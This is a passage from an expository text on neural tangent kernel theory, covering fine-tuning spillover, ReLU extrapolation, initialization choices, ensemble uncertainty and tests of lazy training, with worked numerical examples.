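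As in least squares, stopping early leaves the error in components with small eigenvalues mostly uncorrected. Jacot and colleagues computed the three leading components of 512 handwritten digits under the kernel of a network of width 10,000. The eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, and the error in each component shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. By time 100, training has removed 99 percent of the error in the first component but only about 10 percent in the second. Because the first component is almost a constant function, a network stopped then would have corrected its average output but kept most of its initial error in distinguishing digits.

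### The null space of the tangent features

The linear model keeps its initial output on every input orthogonal to the training inputs. In the linearized network, the null space consists of parameter changes orthogonal to every training example's *tangent features*. An input therefore keeps its initial output, whatever the targets, only if its tangent features are orthogonal to those of every training input, which means that its kernel value with each of them is zero.

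Networks of ReLU units show how different this condition is. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, give the tangent features of a very wide network with one hidden layer of such units. A hidden unit contributes to the tangent features of an input only if it is active, meaning that its output on that input is positive. If the units have no bias terms, averaging over random Gaussian weights gives the kernel

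$$k(x, x') = \frac{\pi - \psi}{\pi}\, x \cdot x' + \frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\| \sin\psi}{2\pi},$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the two inputs. Suppose training raises the output at $(1, 1)$ by 1, and compare the changes elsewhere with those in the two-weight linear model.

| Input | Change in the linear model | Change in the wide ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), trained | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
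| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.16 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 |

The output in the off-data direction $(1, -1)$ no longer stays at its initial value. A quarter of the hidden units are active on both $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, so changing their weights to fit the training input $(1, 1)$ also changes the output at $(1, -1)$. The output at $(-1, -1)$ stays at its initial value, even though that input lies in the span of the training input, because no hidden unit is active on two opposite inputs.

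The difference grows in high dimensions, where random inputs are usually almost orthogonal. Fitting one example would shift the ReLU network's output at nearly every other input of the same length by about 16 percent of the correction at that example, while the linear model's outputs would barely change.

### Fine-tuning on a few examples

A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model usually wants the correction to change its outputs on only some inputs. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues ask when gradient descent can do this. They define *spillover* as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on a chosen set of evaluation inputs, such as those whose outputs the developer wants to preserve.

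Their central quantity is the *tangent-space overlap*, $\gamma$. The fine-tuning examples' tangent features span a set of parameter directions. In the linearized model, moving the parameters one unit in any of these directions changes the evaluation outputs by some average squared amount, and $\gamma^2$ is the smallest such amount. If $\gamma$ is positive, every direction in which gradient descent can move the parameters changes the outputs on the evaluation inputs.

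For the linearized model, the lower bound takes two steps. Let $r$ be the vector of residuals on the fine-tuning examples and $\sigma_{\max}$ the largest singular value of their tangent-feature matrix. A parameter change of length $\|\Delta\|$ can change the fine-tuning outputs by at most $\sigma_{\max}\|\Delta\|$, so fitting the examples requires $\|\Delta\| \ge \|r\|/\sigma_{\max}$. Gradient descent makes this change entirely within the fine-tuning directions, so

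$$\text{spillover} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\|\Delta\|^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2 .$$

With one fine-tuning example, both inequalities hold with equality. In the one-point example, if the evaluation inputs are 1 and 3, equally weighted, $\gamma^2$ is 0.184 and the spillover is 0.033. If the only evaluation input is 3, $\gamma^2$ falls to 0.00012 and the spillover to 0.00002.

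Awasthi and colleagues prove the same bound, up to a constant factor, for nonlinear models of finite width. They assume the tangent features vary smoothly and the residuals are small enough to keep training in the lazy regime. The tangent features then change only slightly as the weights move, so training can leave the initial fine-tuning directions, but only by a distance proportional to the square of the residuals.

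Gradient descent already finds the smallest parameter change that fits the examples, so keeping the parameters close to their starting values does not by itself prevent spillover. The size of that change also depends on the scale of the tangent features. Multiplying them all by 10 multiplies every kernel value by 100, which cancels in $k(x,X)K^{-1}$. The parameters then move a tenth as far, but the trained function is the same. Penalizing movement reduces spillover, but with one fine-tuning example it shrinks the intended change in output by the same factor as the unintended ones.

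Keeping an output fixed can require the parameters to move farther. In the one-point example, we can fix the output at input 1 by adding a second training example there, with the initial output, −0.3, as its target. The parameters then have to move 0.75 instead of 0.60. The output at input 3, which hardly moved before, falls from 0.80 to 0.73.

Awasthi and colleagues tested their account on a linear model and a small network with one attention layer. They pretrained each model on two populations of inputs, A and B, then fine-tuned it on a few examples from A with altered labels and measured the resulting change on B, or spillover. In one set of experiments, the inputs from each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and they varied how many directions the two subspaces shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, going from no shared directions to six raised the average spillover from 0.0026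 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention network. With 100 fine-tuning examples, penalizing parameter movement reduced that movement substantially, but large overlap between the subspaces still produced large spillover.

A second set of experiments gave both populations the same mean but spread B more widely. Spillover on B grew as its inputs moved further from the fine-tuning examples. This test doesn't fully separate the effect of distance from that of input size, because inputs from a wider population are larger, and in a linear model doubling an input doubles the change in its output.

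The bound weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because $\gamma$ measures the smallest effect of any direction, and more examples add more directions. A small $\gamma$ doesn't rule out spillover, since training may move in a direction with a much larger effect. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that overlap could explain "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. They haven't tested this on language models. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* independently reports that models that move similar distances in parameter space can lose very different amounts of broad capability.

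### How the kernel shapes extrapolation

Unlike the Gaussian kernel, the ReLU kernel doesn't fall to zero with distance. Here is the correction from the one-point example again, next to the correction a wide ReLU network would make if its hidden units also had random Gaussian biases. The residual is 0.6 in both cases.

| Input | Correction with the Gaussian kernel | Correction with the ReLU kernel |
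|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.364 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.648 |
| 100 | 0 | 9.85 |

The ReLU correction dips slightly and then grows, with a slope that approaches 0.095 per unit. More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that along any ray from the origin, the function learned by a very wide two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line, and the gap between its slope and the limiting slope shrinks at least as fast as one over the distance. They also trained ordinary ReLU networks of various depths and widths, and found that straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range explained over 99 percent of the variance. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

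The formula that Xu and colleagues use has no $f_0$ term, so their theorem describes the correction, or a network whose initial outputs are all zero. A ReLU network's initial function also becomes linear far enough along a ray, because each hidden unit is linear on either side of the point where it switches on. Far from the data, the initial function and the correction therefore both typically grow in proportion to distance, and both still contribute substantially to the output. With the Gaussian kernel, the initial function dominates there.

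Straight-line extrapolation is correct if the target is linear and the data cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues prove that a very wide ReLU network learns a linear function of $d$ inputs exactly from $2d$ examples, placed along $d$ orthogonal directions and their opposites. A linear model would need only the $d$ orthogonal points. The ReLU network also needs their opposites because, without biases, fitting one point leaves the output at its opposite unchanged. This result again leaves out $f_0$. With a random initial function, the trained network would keep the part of $f_0$ that the $2d$ examples did not remove. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on linear targets, extrapolation error was much larger when the training data had one coordinate fixed or some coordinates restricted to one sign.

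Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, keep the initial function and describe the whole shape of the correction. For a wide ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, they show that the trained function $g$ approximately minimizes

$$\int \frac{\big(g''(x) - f_0''(x)\big)^2}{\zeta(x)}\, dx$$

among functions that fit the data. The second derivative measures curvature, so training makes the *difference* from $f_0$ as smooth as the data allow. If $f_0$ is jagged, the trained function keeps the jaggedness between the training points.

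The weight $\zeta(x)$ comes from the distribution of the initial weights and biases. It is large where many hidden units switch on, since the network can bend most easily there. With suitable uniform distributions, $\zeta$ is constant over the data, and the correction is a *natural cubic spline*, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that join at the training points. With Gaussian weights and biases of equal variance, $1/\zeta$ grows as $(1 + x^2)^2$. The penalty on curvature is then 100 times as large at $x = 3$ as at $x = 0$, so the correction bends mostly near the origin. Jin and Montúfar also show that a suitable distribution can produce any such weighting.

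For one input variable, the result applies within the range of the training data, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the width. It holds only approximately unless a suitable straight line is first subtracted from the targets, because a straight line's second derivative is zero. For several input variables and a suitable uniform initialization, there is a formula that also applies outside the data. The correction is a weighted sum of the cubed distances to the training inputs, plus a linear function. The weights satisfy two conditions that cancel the cubic and quadratic growth far from the data, so the correction grows at most linearly there, as in the theorem of Xu and colleagues.

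With one input, this formula again gives the natural cubic spline, which continues in straight lines beyond the data. If the residuals at −1, 0 and 1 are 0, 0.6 and 0, the spline correction is 0.41 at 0.5, returns to zero at 1 and then follows the line $-0.9(x - 1)$. It lowers the output by 1.8 at 3 and by 8.1 at 10, although the initial function was already correct at 1. With the same residuals, the Gaussian kernel lowers the output by 0.10 at 3 and by almost nothing at 10.

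## Choosing the initial function

In the lazy regime, a trained network keeps whatever part of its initial function training doesn't remove, so choosing that function partly determines how the network behaves in directions the data don't span. Most networks start from a random function simply because their initial weights are random. A zero initial function gives a single model lower error on average, but random starts can be worth the extra error when there are several models, because the models then disagree most where the data constrain them least, and a user can treat that disagreement as a warning.

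### The average cost of a random start

Zhang and colleagues prove the regrouped formula as a theorem. The trained function equals the function that training would reach from a zero initial function, plus the part of $f_0$ that the same training would not recover from $f_0$'s values at the training inputs.

A second theorem gives the effect on expected error. Let $e(x)$ be the error of the zero-start solution at $x$ and $b(x)$ the leftover. The trained model's squared error is

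$$(e + b)^2 = e^2 + 2eb + b^2 .$$

The leftover $b$ is linear in $f_0$, so if the random initial function averages to zero at every input, $b$ does too, and the middle term vanishes on average. The expected error is then the error from starting at zero plus the average of $b^2$, which can't be negative, so a random start of this kind does no better on average.

A single random draw can still give a smaller error than a zero start. In the one-point example, the trained output at input 1 was 0.06 with the random start and would be 0.61 with a zero start, so the random start is closer if the correct output is 0. But a Gaussian initialization is just as likely to produce $-f_0$, which would give 1.15. The squared errors of the two draws, 0.004 and 1.32, average 0.66, while the zero start has a squared error of 0.37. The difference of 0.29 is the square of the leftover.

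The theorem assumes that $f_0$ is random with mean zero, so it doesn't apply to a well-chosen initial function. Zhang and colleagues note that such a function, for instance one obtained by meta-learning on related tasks, could lower the error. When no such function is known, they recommend setting $f_0$ to zero.

### Removing the initial function but keeping the kernel

Setting all the initial weights to zero or tiny values makes the initial function zero or nearly zero, but it also stops or slows training. In the earlier network $a \cdot w \cdot x$, if both weights are zero, the gradient is zero and the weights never change. If both are 0.01, the kernel value at $x = 1$ is 0.0002, compared with 2 when both are 1, so training is initially 10,000 times slower. By the time the output reaches 1, the weights have grown a hundredfold and the network is no longer in the lazy regime.

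Setting only the last layer to zero avoids the stall, but the hidden layers then have no tangent features at the start, and a very wide network's kernel lacks their contribution throughout training. Chizat and Bach proposed a "doubling trick" that duplicates the units of the last hidden layer and gives the duplicates opposite output weights. Zhang and colleagues show that this doubles the kernel contributions of the top two layers of weights and removes those of every layer below.

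Their own method, *antisymmetric initialization*, duplicates the whole network. The new model's output is

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\, f(x; \theta) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\, f(x; \theta') ,$$

and both copies start from the same weights $\theta_0$, so their outputs cancel exactly. The combined model's tangent features are the original ones multiplied by $1/\sqrt{2}$ for the first copy and by $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for the second. In the kernel, each copy contributes half of the original value, so the sum is the original kernel. The first gradient step moves the two copies in opposite directions, and their outputs stop canceling. Subtracting a frozen copy of the initial network from the network being trained also gives a zero start with the same kernel, and leaves only one set of weights to train.

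Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten points from the curve $\sin(4x)$, using a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units. With ordinary random weights, the trained network passed through the points but fluctuated between them, and the theorem accurately predicted its output at 500 test inputs. The remaining part of $f_0$ was mainly its rapid oscillations, which ten points can't determine. With antisymmetric initialization, the fitted curve was much flatter and the training loss fell much faster. Doubling the network's size without making the copies cancel didn't give the same speed-up. These experiments exaggerate the problem because the initial weights were ten times the usual Glorot scale, which can multiply the initial output by as much as 1,000 across three layers.

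They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on Boston house prices, using 400 houses for training and 106 for testing. The formula again predicted the ordinary network's outputs well, and antisymmetric initialization gave a much smaller test error. They also tested the method outside the lazy regime by training a network with four hidden layers of 400 units on MNIST, using Adam and cross-entropy loss, neither of which the theorems cover. With antisymmetric initialization, training and test accuracy both exceeded 90 percent after one pass through the data and were higher than with ordinary initialization. The advantage was largest early in training, since training removes part of $f_0$.

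A model that starts from zero can be wrong to predict zero in directions its training data do not span. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that learns to reproduce its input. A linear autoencoder initialized at zero outputs only linear combinations of its training examples. For any input orthogonal to those examples, it outputs zero, although the right answer is the input itself. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018) reports that larger random initializations add noise to this behavior. Starting from the identity function would bring the output closer to the right answer, while random noise does not do so on average.

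### Random starts in high dimensions

The effect of a random initial function shrinks as the amount of data grows, but only slowly in high dimensions. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2024) extends the analysis to networks stopped at any time. Learning a target $f^*$ from the initial function $f_0$ gives the same error as learning $f^* - f_0$ from zero. So even if the target is smooth, the network also has to learn the roughness of $f_0$.

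Roughness here is relative to the kernel. A function has a relative smoothness of at least 1 if its kernel norm is finite, and lower values mean that more of the function lies in components that the kernel fits slowly. For a wide ReLU network with $d$ inputs, the initial function $f_0$ has a relative smoothness of $3/(d+1)$. With two or more inputs, $f_0$ has infinite kernel norm, so no correction with finite kernel norm could remove it completely.

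With $n$ training examples, the squared error then shrinks roughly as $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, even with a well-chosen stopping time. Chen and colleagues also prove that it can't shrink faster when noisy data are spread evenly over a sphere. For $d = 10$, halving the error takes about 20 times as much data. If training started from zero and the target had finite kernel norm, halving the error would take less than four times as much data. For $d = 100$, the two factors are about 20 billion and 4.

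In experiments with 5 and 10 input dimensions, the error fell faster with more data under antisymmetric (or "mirrored") initialization than under standard initialization. The estimated relative smoothness of the targets in three image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, was far above that of $f_0$, which is only about 0.004 for MNIST's 784 pixels. According to the theory, the random initial function should therefore be the main obstacle to learning these datasets.

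But networks with standard initialization do learn from images. Chen and colleagues conclude that mirrored initialization is better, but also that kernel theory may not explain why real networks perform well. The second conclusion limits the first, because a network that learns features may not keep the part of the initial function $f_0$ that the kernel formula predicts will remain. The rates also describe how quickly the error shrinks, not how large it is, so if $f_0$ is small compared with the target, what remains of it may be tolerable even though it fades slowly.

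### When the initial scale changes the kernel

Larger initial weights enlarge $f_0$ and can also keep a network from generalizing. In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (images of house numbers), changing only the scale of the first layer's random initial weights. With a sine activation and a large enough scale, the networks classified every training image correctly but did no better than chance on test images.

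The kernel explains this. If the first layer barely moves and has weights of standard deviation $\sigma$, a wide sine network with random phases behaves like a kernel machine with

$$k(x, x') \propto e^{-\sigma^2 \|x - x'\|^2 / 2} .$$

At $\sigma = 1$, this is the Gaussian kernel of the one-point example, and fitting an input changes the output at distance 1 by 61 percent of the correction. At $\sigma = 3$, the change is only 1 percent. With a large enough $\sigma$, fitting a training image changes the output almost only at that image. Mehta and colleagues proved a similar bound for their networks, which had no phases. Memorization persisted across a wide range of learning rates for the first layer, so they also ruled out a badly chosen rate as the cause.

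With ReLU units, test accuracy fell less and then leveled off. Multiplying a ReLU network's first-layer weights by a constant only multiplies its output, so the kernel does not become narrower. Mehta and colleagues attribute the ReLU result to the loss instead. With squared error, the gradient depends on the output minus the target, and if the initial outputs are large, this difference mostly reflects their random values. They argue that scaling up the targets to match would remove this effect. Antisymmetric initialization should also help, since it removes the large initial outputs. It would remove them in the sine network too, but that network would still memorize because its kernel would stay just as narrow.

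### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Infinitely wide networks of the same design share a kernel, so if antisymmetric initialization starts them all at the zero function, training on the same data takes them all to the same function. Their outputs then match as closely far from the data as near it, which is a disadvantage when several models are trained to see where their predictions differ. Random initialization gives each model a different leftover, the part of its initial function that training does not remove. Averaging the outputs of $M$ independently initialized models divides the expected squared leftover by $M$, so an ensemble can recover most of the accuracy of a zero start and still show where its members' outputs differ.

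The disagreement is easiest to calculate if $f_0$ is a draw from a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions whose outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Suppose its mean is zero and the covariance between its outputs at $x$ and $x'$ is $k(x, x') = e^{-(x - x')^2/2}$. Before training, the variance across draws is 1 at every input. Training on one example at input 0 with the same kernel leaves $f_0(x) - k(x, 0)f_0(0)$, whose variance is

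$$1 - 2k(x,0)^2 + k(x,0)^2 = 1 - k(x, 0)^2 .$$

The variance between models is zero at the training input, about 0.63 at $x = 1$ and 1.00 at $x = 3$, where the models differ almost as much as they did before training. The average squared leftover in Zhang and colleagues' theorem has the same values, so the extra error that a random start adds to one model equals the variance between models.

Bayesian inference gives the same variance. Suppose the Gaussian process is our prior over the unknown target function $g$, and we observe that $g(0) = 1$. The leftover $g(x) - k(x,0)g(0)$ has zero covariance with $g(0)$, since $k(x, 0) - k(x, 0) = 0$. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so observing $g(0)$ doesn't change the leftover's distribution. The posterior, which is the distribution of $g$ given the observation, is therefore the distribution of $k(x, 0)$ plus the leftover.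 Drawing a function from the prior and then training it on the example produces a sample from this posterior. Matthews and colleagues (2017) called this procedure *sample-then-optimize*.

The variance depends on the kernel and the training inputs, but not on the targets. If the target at 0 were 100, the variance at 1 would still be 0.63. Disagreement therefore shows how weakly the data constrain a prediction under the assumed prior, but it can't show that the prior is wrong.

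### Randomized prior functions

If the observed targets are noisy, fitting them exactly makes the ensemble too confident at the training inputs. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the procedure that allows for noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For a linear model whose weights have independent Gaussian priors of variance $\lambda$, draw weights $\tilde{w}$ from the prior, add fresh noise to each target to get $\tilde{y}_i$, and minimize

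$$\sum_i (\tilde{y}_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\|w - \tilde{w}\|^2 .$$

The minimizer is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior. As the noise and the penalty's weight go to zero together, the minimizer approaches the interpolating solution nearest to $\tilde{w}$, which is the solution gradient descent reaches from $\tilde{w}$. In the Gaussian-process example, a noise variance of 0.25 raises the ensemble's variance from 0 to 0.20 at the training input and from 0.63 to 0.71 at $x = 1$.

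For neural networks, Osband and colleagues separate the prior from the initial weights. Each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network and a *prior function*, a second random network that stays fixed, and training fits this sum to the data. In the linear case, this method is equivalent to penalizing distance from $\tilde{w}$, but it worked significantly better in their deep reinforcement learning experiments. They suggest that initial weights otherwise have to serve both as a prior and as a good starting point for optimization. The separation also protects the prior from weight decay, which would gradually erase a component of the trainable weights that the training data leave unchanged.

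Prior functions can help with exploration, in which an agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find rewards. If the agent has never received a reward, an ensemble without prior functions may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to try anything new. With prior functions, some members predict high rewards in situations the agent hasn't visited. The agent follows one randomly chosen member in each episode, so it sometimes seeks out these situations and collects data there.

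### Why ordinary wide networks don't sample the posterior

The Bayesian argument requires the covariance of $f_0$ to equal the correction's kernel, up to a constant factor. The two differ in a wide network when every layer is trained. The network's output is linear in the last layer's weights, so $f_0(x)$ is the inner product of those weights with their own tangent features. Its covariance $c(x, x')$ is therefore the last layer's contribution to the neural tangent kernel. The correction uses the full kernel $k = c + h$, where $h$ is the hidden layers' contribution. The leftover is then generally correlated with the values of $f_0$ at the training inputs, so the independence argument fails. Lee and colleagues pointed out that training only the last layer restores the match, but this gives up training the hidden layers.

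In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) train every layer of a network and still obtain a sample from a Bayesian posterior. For each network, they draw a second set of random weights, set the last layer's weights in that set to zero, and take the inner product of the set with the network's initial tangent features. They add the resulting random function, $\delta(x)$, to the network's output and leave it untrained. In a very wide network, $\delta$ has covariance $h$ and is independent of the initial function $f_0$, which has covariance $c$. Their sum therefore has covariance $c + h = k$, the neural tangent kernel. After training with squared error, the network's output plus $\delta$ is a sample from the posterior whose prior covariance is $k$.

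We can calculate the effect for the previous section's wide ReLU network, which has no biases and is trained on the input $(1, 1)$. The table gives the variance of the trained output across random initializations.

| Input | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained | All layers trained, with δ added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), trained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
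| (1, −1) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.95 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

He et al. prove that the order of the columns is the same for any wide network, so an ensemble with $\delta$ is never more confident than an ordinary one. However, all three methods share a limitation at $(3, 3)$. Every ReLU network without biases triples its output when its input triples, so all the models agree there whether or not the real target triples too.

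On a one-dimensional curve with 20 training points in two clusters, an ensemble with $\delta$ closely matched the exact posterior, while an ordinary ensemble was overconfident away from the clusters. He and colleagues then trained ensembles on the first 700,000 records of a 2008 flight-delay dataset and tested them on later flights. Their method did slightly worse than ordinary ensembles on flights immediately after the training period but degraded less on flights later in the year.

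For classification, they trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST and tested them on a mixture of MNIST digits and NotMNIST letters, counting every answer on a letter as wrong. Among predictions with at least 60 percent confidence, the error was over 15 percent lower with $\delta$ than with the other methods, though the error on the digits was about 0.2 percent higher. In a harder test, they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Adding $\delta$ reduced the error on CIFAR-10, but it didn't clearly improve how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

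The size of $\delta$ also needs tuning. Because training never changes it, He and colleagues had to scale the classification targets to match it, and scales that gave higher accuracy on familiar images gave less cautious predictions on unfamiliar ones. The variances in the table also depend on the scale of the initial weights, so a user needs a reason for choosing that scale before interpreting disagreement as a probability of error.

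## Testing whether a network follows the linear formula

The kernel formula describes a real network only if the network's tangent features barely changed during training. Given the initial and trained weights, one can check whether the formula applies in three ways: compare the network's outputs with those of its linearization, measure how much the kernel changed, or measure how much the weights changed. Only the first tests the formula's predictions directly, and its result depends on which inputs one compares.

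### Comparing outputs with the linearized network

For squared error, the kernel formula gives the linearized network's outputs directly. For other losses, or to include mini-batches and momentum, one can train the linearized network from the same initial weights as the original network, with the same data and step size, and compare the two.

Agreement on the training inputs is almost no evidence that a network follows the linear formula, because any two models that fit the data exactly agree there. We can show this by adding a second input to the earlier network $a \cdot w \cdot x$, so that its output is $a(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$. Its only training input is $(1, 0)$, so $(0, 1)$ is an off-data direction. We train the network with small steps from two different initializations.

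| Starting weights | Target at (1, 0) | Initial output at (0, 1) | Trained network at (0, 1) | Linearized network at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| all 10 | 103 | 100 | 101.49 | 101.50 |

Both models reach the target at $(1, 0)$ in both rows. At $(0, 1)$, the linearized network overstates the change by half from the first start and by less than 1 percent from the second. As here, it's best to divide the gap between the two models' outputs by the change from the initial output $f_0$, rather than by the output itself. Both outputs include $f_0$, so where training changed little, they look alike even if the linearization gets the change badly wrong.

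Lee and colleagues ran this comparison in 2019. They trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 on 256 images of horses and planes from CIFAR-10. Its outputs, loss and even individual weights closely followed those of the linearized network. The outputs of a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained with momentum on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, also closely followed those of its linearized version. The gap between a network and its linearized version shrank with width and grew with the number of training examples. With cross-entropy loss, the gap became much larger late in training if the two models had separated before their outputs began to grow steadily.

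Their main comparisons used training images, test images and mixtures of two training images. The mixtures lie in the span of the training data, and the test images come from the same source as the training images. The experiments are therefore good evidence that very wide networks can follow their linearizations on inputs similar to the training data, but much weaker evidence about directions in which the training images hardly vary. Anyone who wants to use the formula in those directions needs to test it on inputs chosen for the purpose, such as new inputs with the part spanned by the training inputs removed.

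### Measuring how far the kernel moved

The second test computes the kernel matrix on a fixed set of inputs before and after training. The *relative kernel change* is the size of the difference between the two matrices divided by the size of the initial matrix, where size means the square root of the sum of squared entries. On the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, it is 217 percent for the first start in the table and 2.2 percent for the second.

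We should compute the kernel matrix on both the training inputs and the inputs whose outputs we want to predict, because the formula uses the kernel values between the two groups.

A large relative change in the kernel doesn't always make the formula inaccurate, because multiplying every kernel value by the same factor leaves the trained function unchanged. Stanislav Fort and colleagues therefore introduced a *kernel distance* in 2020 that ignores overall scale. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two kernel matrices, treated as long vectors. But the formula can be inaccurate even when this distance is small. For the first start in the table, the distance is only 0.04, although the linearized network's prediction at $(0, 1)$ was off by half of the actual change. On the training input alone, the distance is exactly zero because each matrix is a single number.

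### Measuring how far the weights moved

The third test takes the least compute, since it needs no data. It divides the distance between the initial and final weights by the length of the initial weights, usually layer by layer. Lee and colleagues applied it to ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained for 131,072 steps on 128 handwritten digits. As the width $n$ grew, the relative change shrank as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the first and last layers and as $1/n$ in the layers between them. The kernel's relative change shrank at close to $1/n$.

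A small movement of the weights doesn't prove that the network is lazy. Suppose a layer connects 10,000 units to 10,000 others, and its random initial weights have variance 1/10,000, so that activations of typical size 1 produce activations of typical size 1. The weight matrix then has length 100. A change of length 1 moves the weights by only 1 percent, but if it lines up with one particular pattern of incoming activations, it changes the outgoing activations for that pattern by about as much as their initial size.

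A large movement in the weights also doesn't prove that a network departs from the linear formula. If the model is $f = ab$ with $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, and training raises the output from 1 to 2, then $b$ doubles. The kernel value $a^2 + b^2$ rises only from 100.01 to 100.07, because almost all of it comes from $a$, which hardly moves.

Training networks of several widths is more informative, because it shows how the movement scales with width. *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (Xu and Ziyin, 2024) predicted that the relative movement in a network with one hidden layer of width $n$ wouldn't shrink with width under feature learning, but would shrink as $n^{-0.5}$, $n^{-1}$ and $n^{-2}$ under three lazy scalings. On CIFAR-10, the measured decay exponents for the lazy scalings were 0.47, 1.08 and 1.93.

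### A criterion to compute before training

All three tests require a trained network. But *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) derives a condition that one can check at the initial weights, by comparing how fast the loss and the tangent features change.

Let $r$ be the vector of initial errors on the training inputs, $\Phi$ the matrix of their tangent features, and $C$ the curvature, meaning the most that $\Phi$ can change per unit of weight movement. With squared error, one gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by about $\eta\|\Phi\|\|r\|$. The loss then falls by a fraction of roughly $2\eta\|\Phi\|^2$, and the tangent features change by a fraction of at most $\eta C\|r\|$. Dividing the second fraction by the first and dropping the factor of 2 gives

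$$\kappa = \frac{\|r\|\; C}{\|\Phi\|^2} ,$$

the initial error times the curvature, divided by the squared gradient of the output. If $\kappa$ is much smaller than 1, the network can remove most of its error before its tangent features change noticeably.

For $f = ab$ with $a = b = s$, the output is $s^2$, its gradient is $(s, s)$ with squared length $2s^2$, and the curvature is 1. So for a target $y$,

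$$\kappa = \frac{|s^2 - y|}{2s^2} .$$

With $s = 10$ and a target of 101, $\kappa$ is $1/200 = 0.005$. Training takes both weights to 10.05, the tangent features change by 0.5 percent, and the linearized model ends at almost the same weights. With $s = 0.1$ and a target of 1, $\kappa$ is $0.99/0.02$, or about 50. Training takes both weights to 1, ten times their initial value. The linearized model keeps using the small initial gradient, so it moves both weights to 5.05 to reach the target. With those weights, the real model would output 25.5 instead of 1.

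Multiplying a model's output by a factor $\alpha$ multiplies both its gradient and its curvature by $\alpha$. Since $\kappa$ divides the curvature by the square of the gradient, it falls as $1/\alpha$ if the initial error stays the same. A model with a large output multiplier needs only a tiny weight change to fit the data. Chizat and colleagues conclude that a large enough multiplier makes nearly any smooth model lazy if its initial output is zero, so laziness is not specific to wide networks.

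The condition on the initial output is necessary in the second example because the multiplier also enlarges that output. With $\alpha = 100{,}000$, the initial output grows from 0.01 to 1,000, so $\kappa$ is still 0.5. If we subtract the initial output and train $\alpha(ab - 0.01)$ instead, the initial error stays at 1 and $\kappa$ falls to 0.0005. Antisymmetric initialization has the same effect.

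A small $\kappa$ at the start doesn't guarantee that the network stays lazy throughout training. Chizat and colleagues prove that after $K$ steps the gap between the two models' training outputs is at most about $K^2\kappa$ times the initial error, provided the gradient and curvature bounds hold throughout a region around the starting point. With $\kappa = 0.005$, this bound exceeds the initial error after about 14 steps and is no longer useful. The criterion uses the largest singular value of $\Phi$, but errors along directions with small singular values take much longer to remove and require the weights to move much further. For models that can fit any targets near their initial outputs, a second theorem covers training of any length, but it requires a larger multiplier when the smallest singular value is small. Conversely, training can be lazy even when $\kappa$ is large.

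The norms in $\kappa$ are computed on the training inputs, so $\kappa$ alone doesn't cover other inputs either. But Chizat and colleagues also bound the distance between the real and linearized models' weights. For a fixed training time and an initial output of zero, that distance shrinks as $1/\alpha^2$ as $\alpha$ grows. Because the output is multiplied by $\alpha$, the two models' outputs differ by order $1/\alpha$ at any given input, whether or not it is in the training data. Comparing the models' weights is therefore a stronger test than comparing their outputs on the training data.

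### Width, output scale and balance between layers

In a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units and initial weights of typical size 1, the regime depends on how the output multiplier and the learning rate change with width.

| Output multiplier | Learning rate | Initial output | Change in each unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{n}$ | constant | about 1 | about $1/\sqrt{n}$ | lazy |
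| $1/n$ | constant | about $1/\sqrt{n}$ | almost none | no learning |
| $1/n$ | proportional to $n$ | about $1/\sqrt{n}$ | about 1 | feature learning |

The units' initial contributions have random signs, so their sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Training changes the units in a coordinated direction, so the sum of their changes grows as $n$. To change the output by 1 with 10,000 units, each unit has to change by about 0.01 in the first row and by about 1 in the third. The second row uses the same multiplier as the third, but its gradients are so small that a constant learning rate leaves the network near its initialization.

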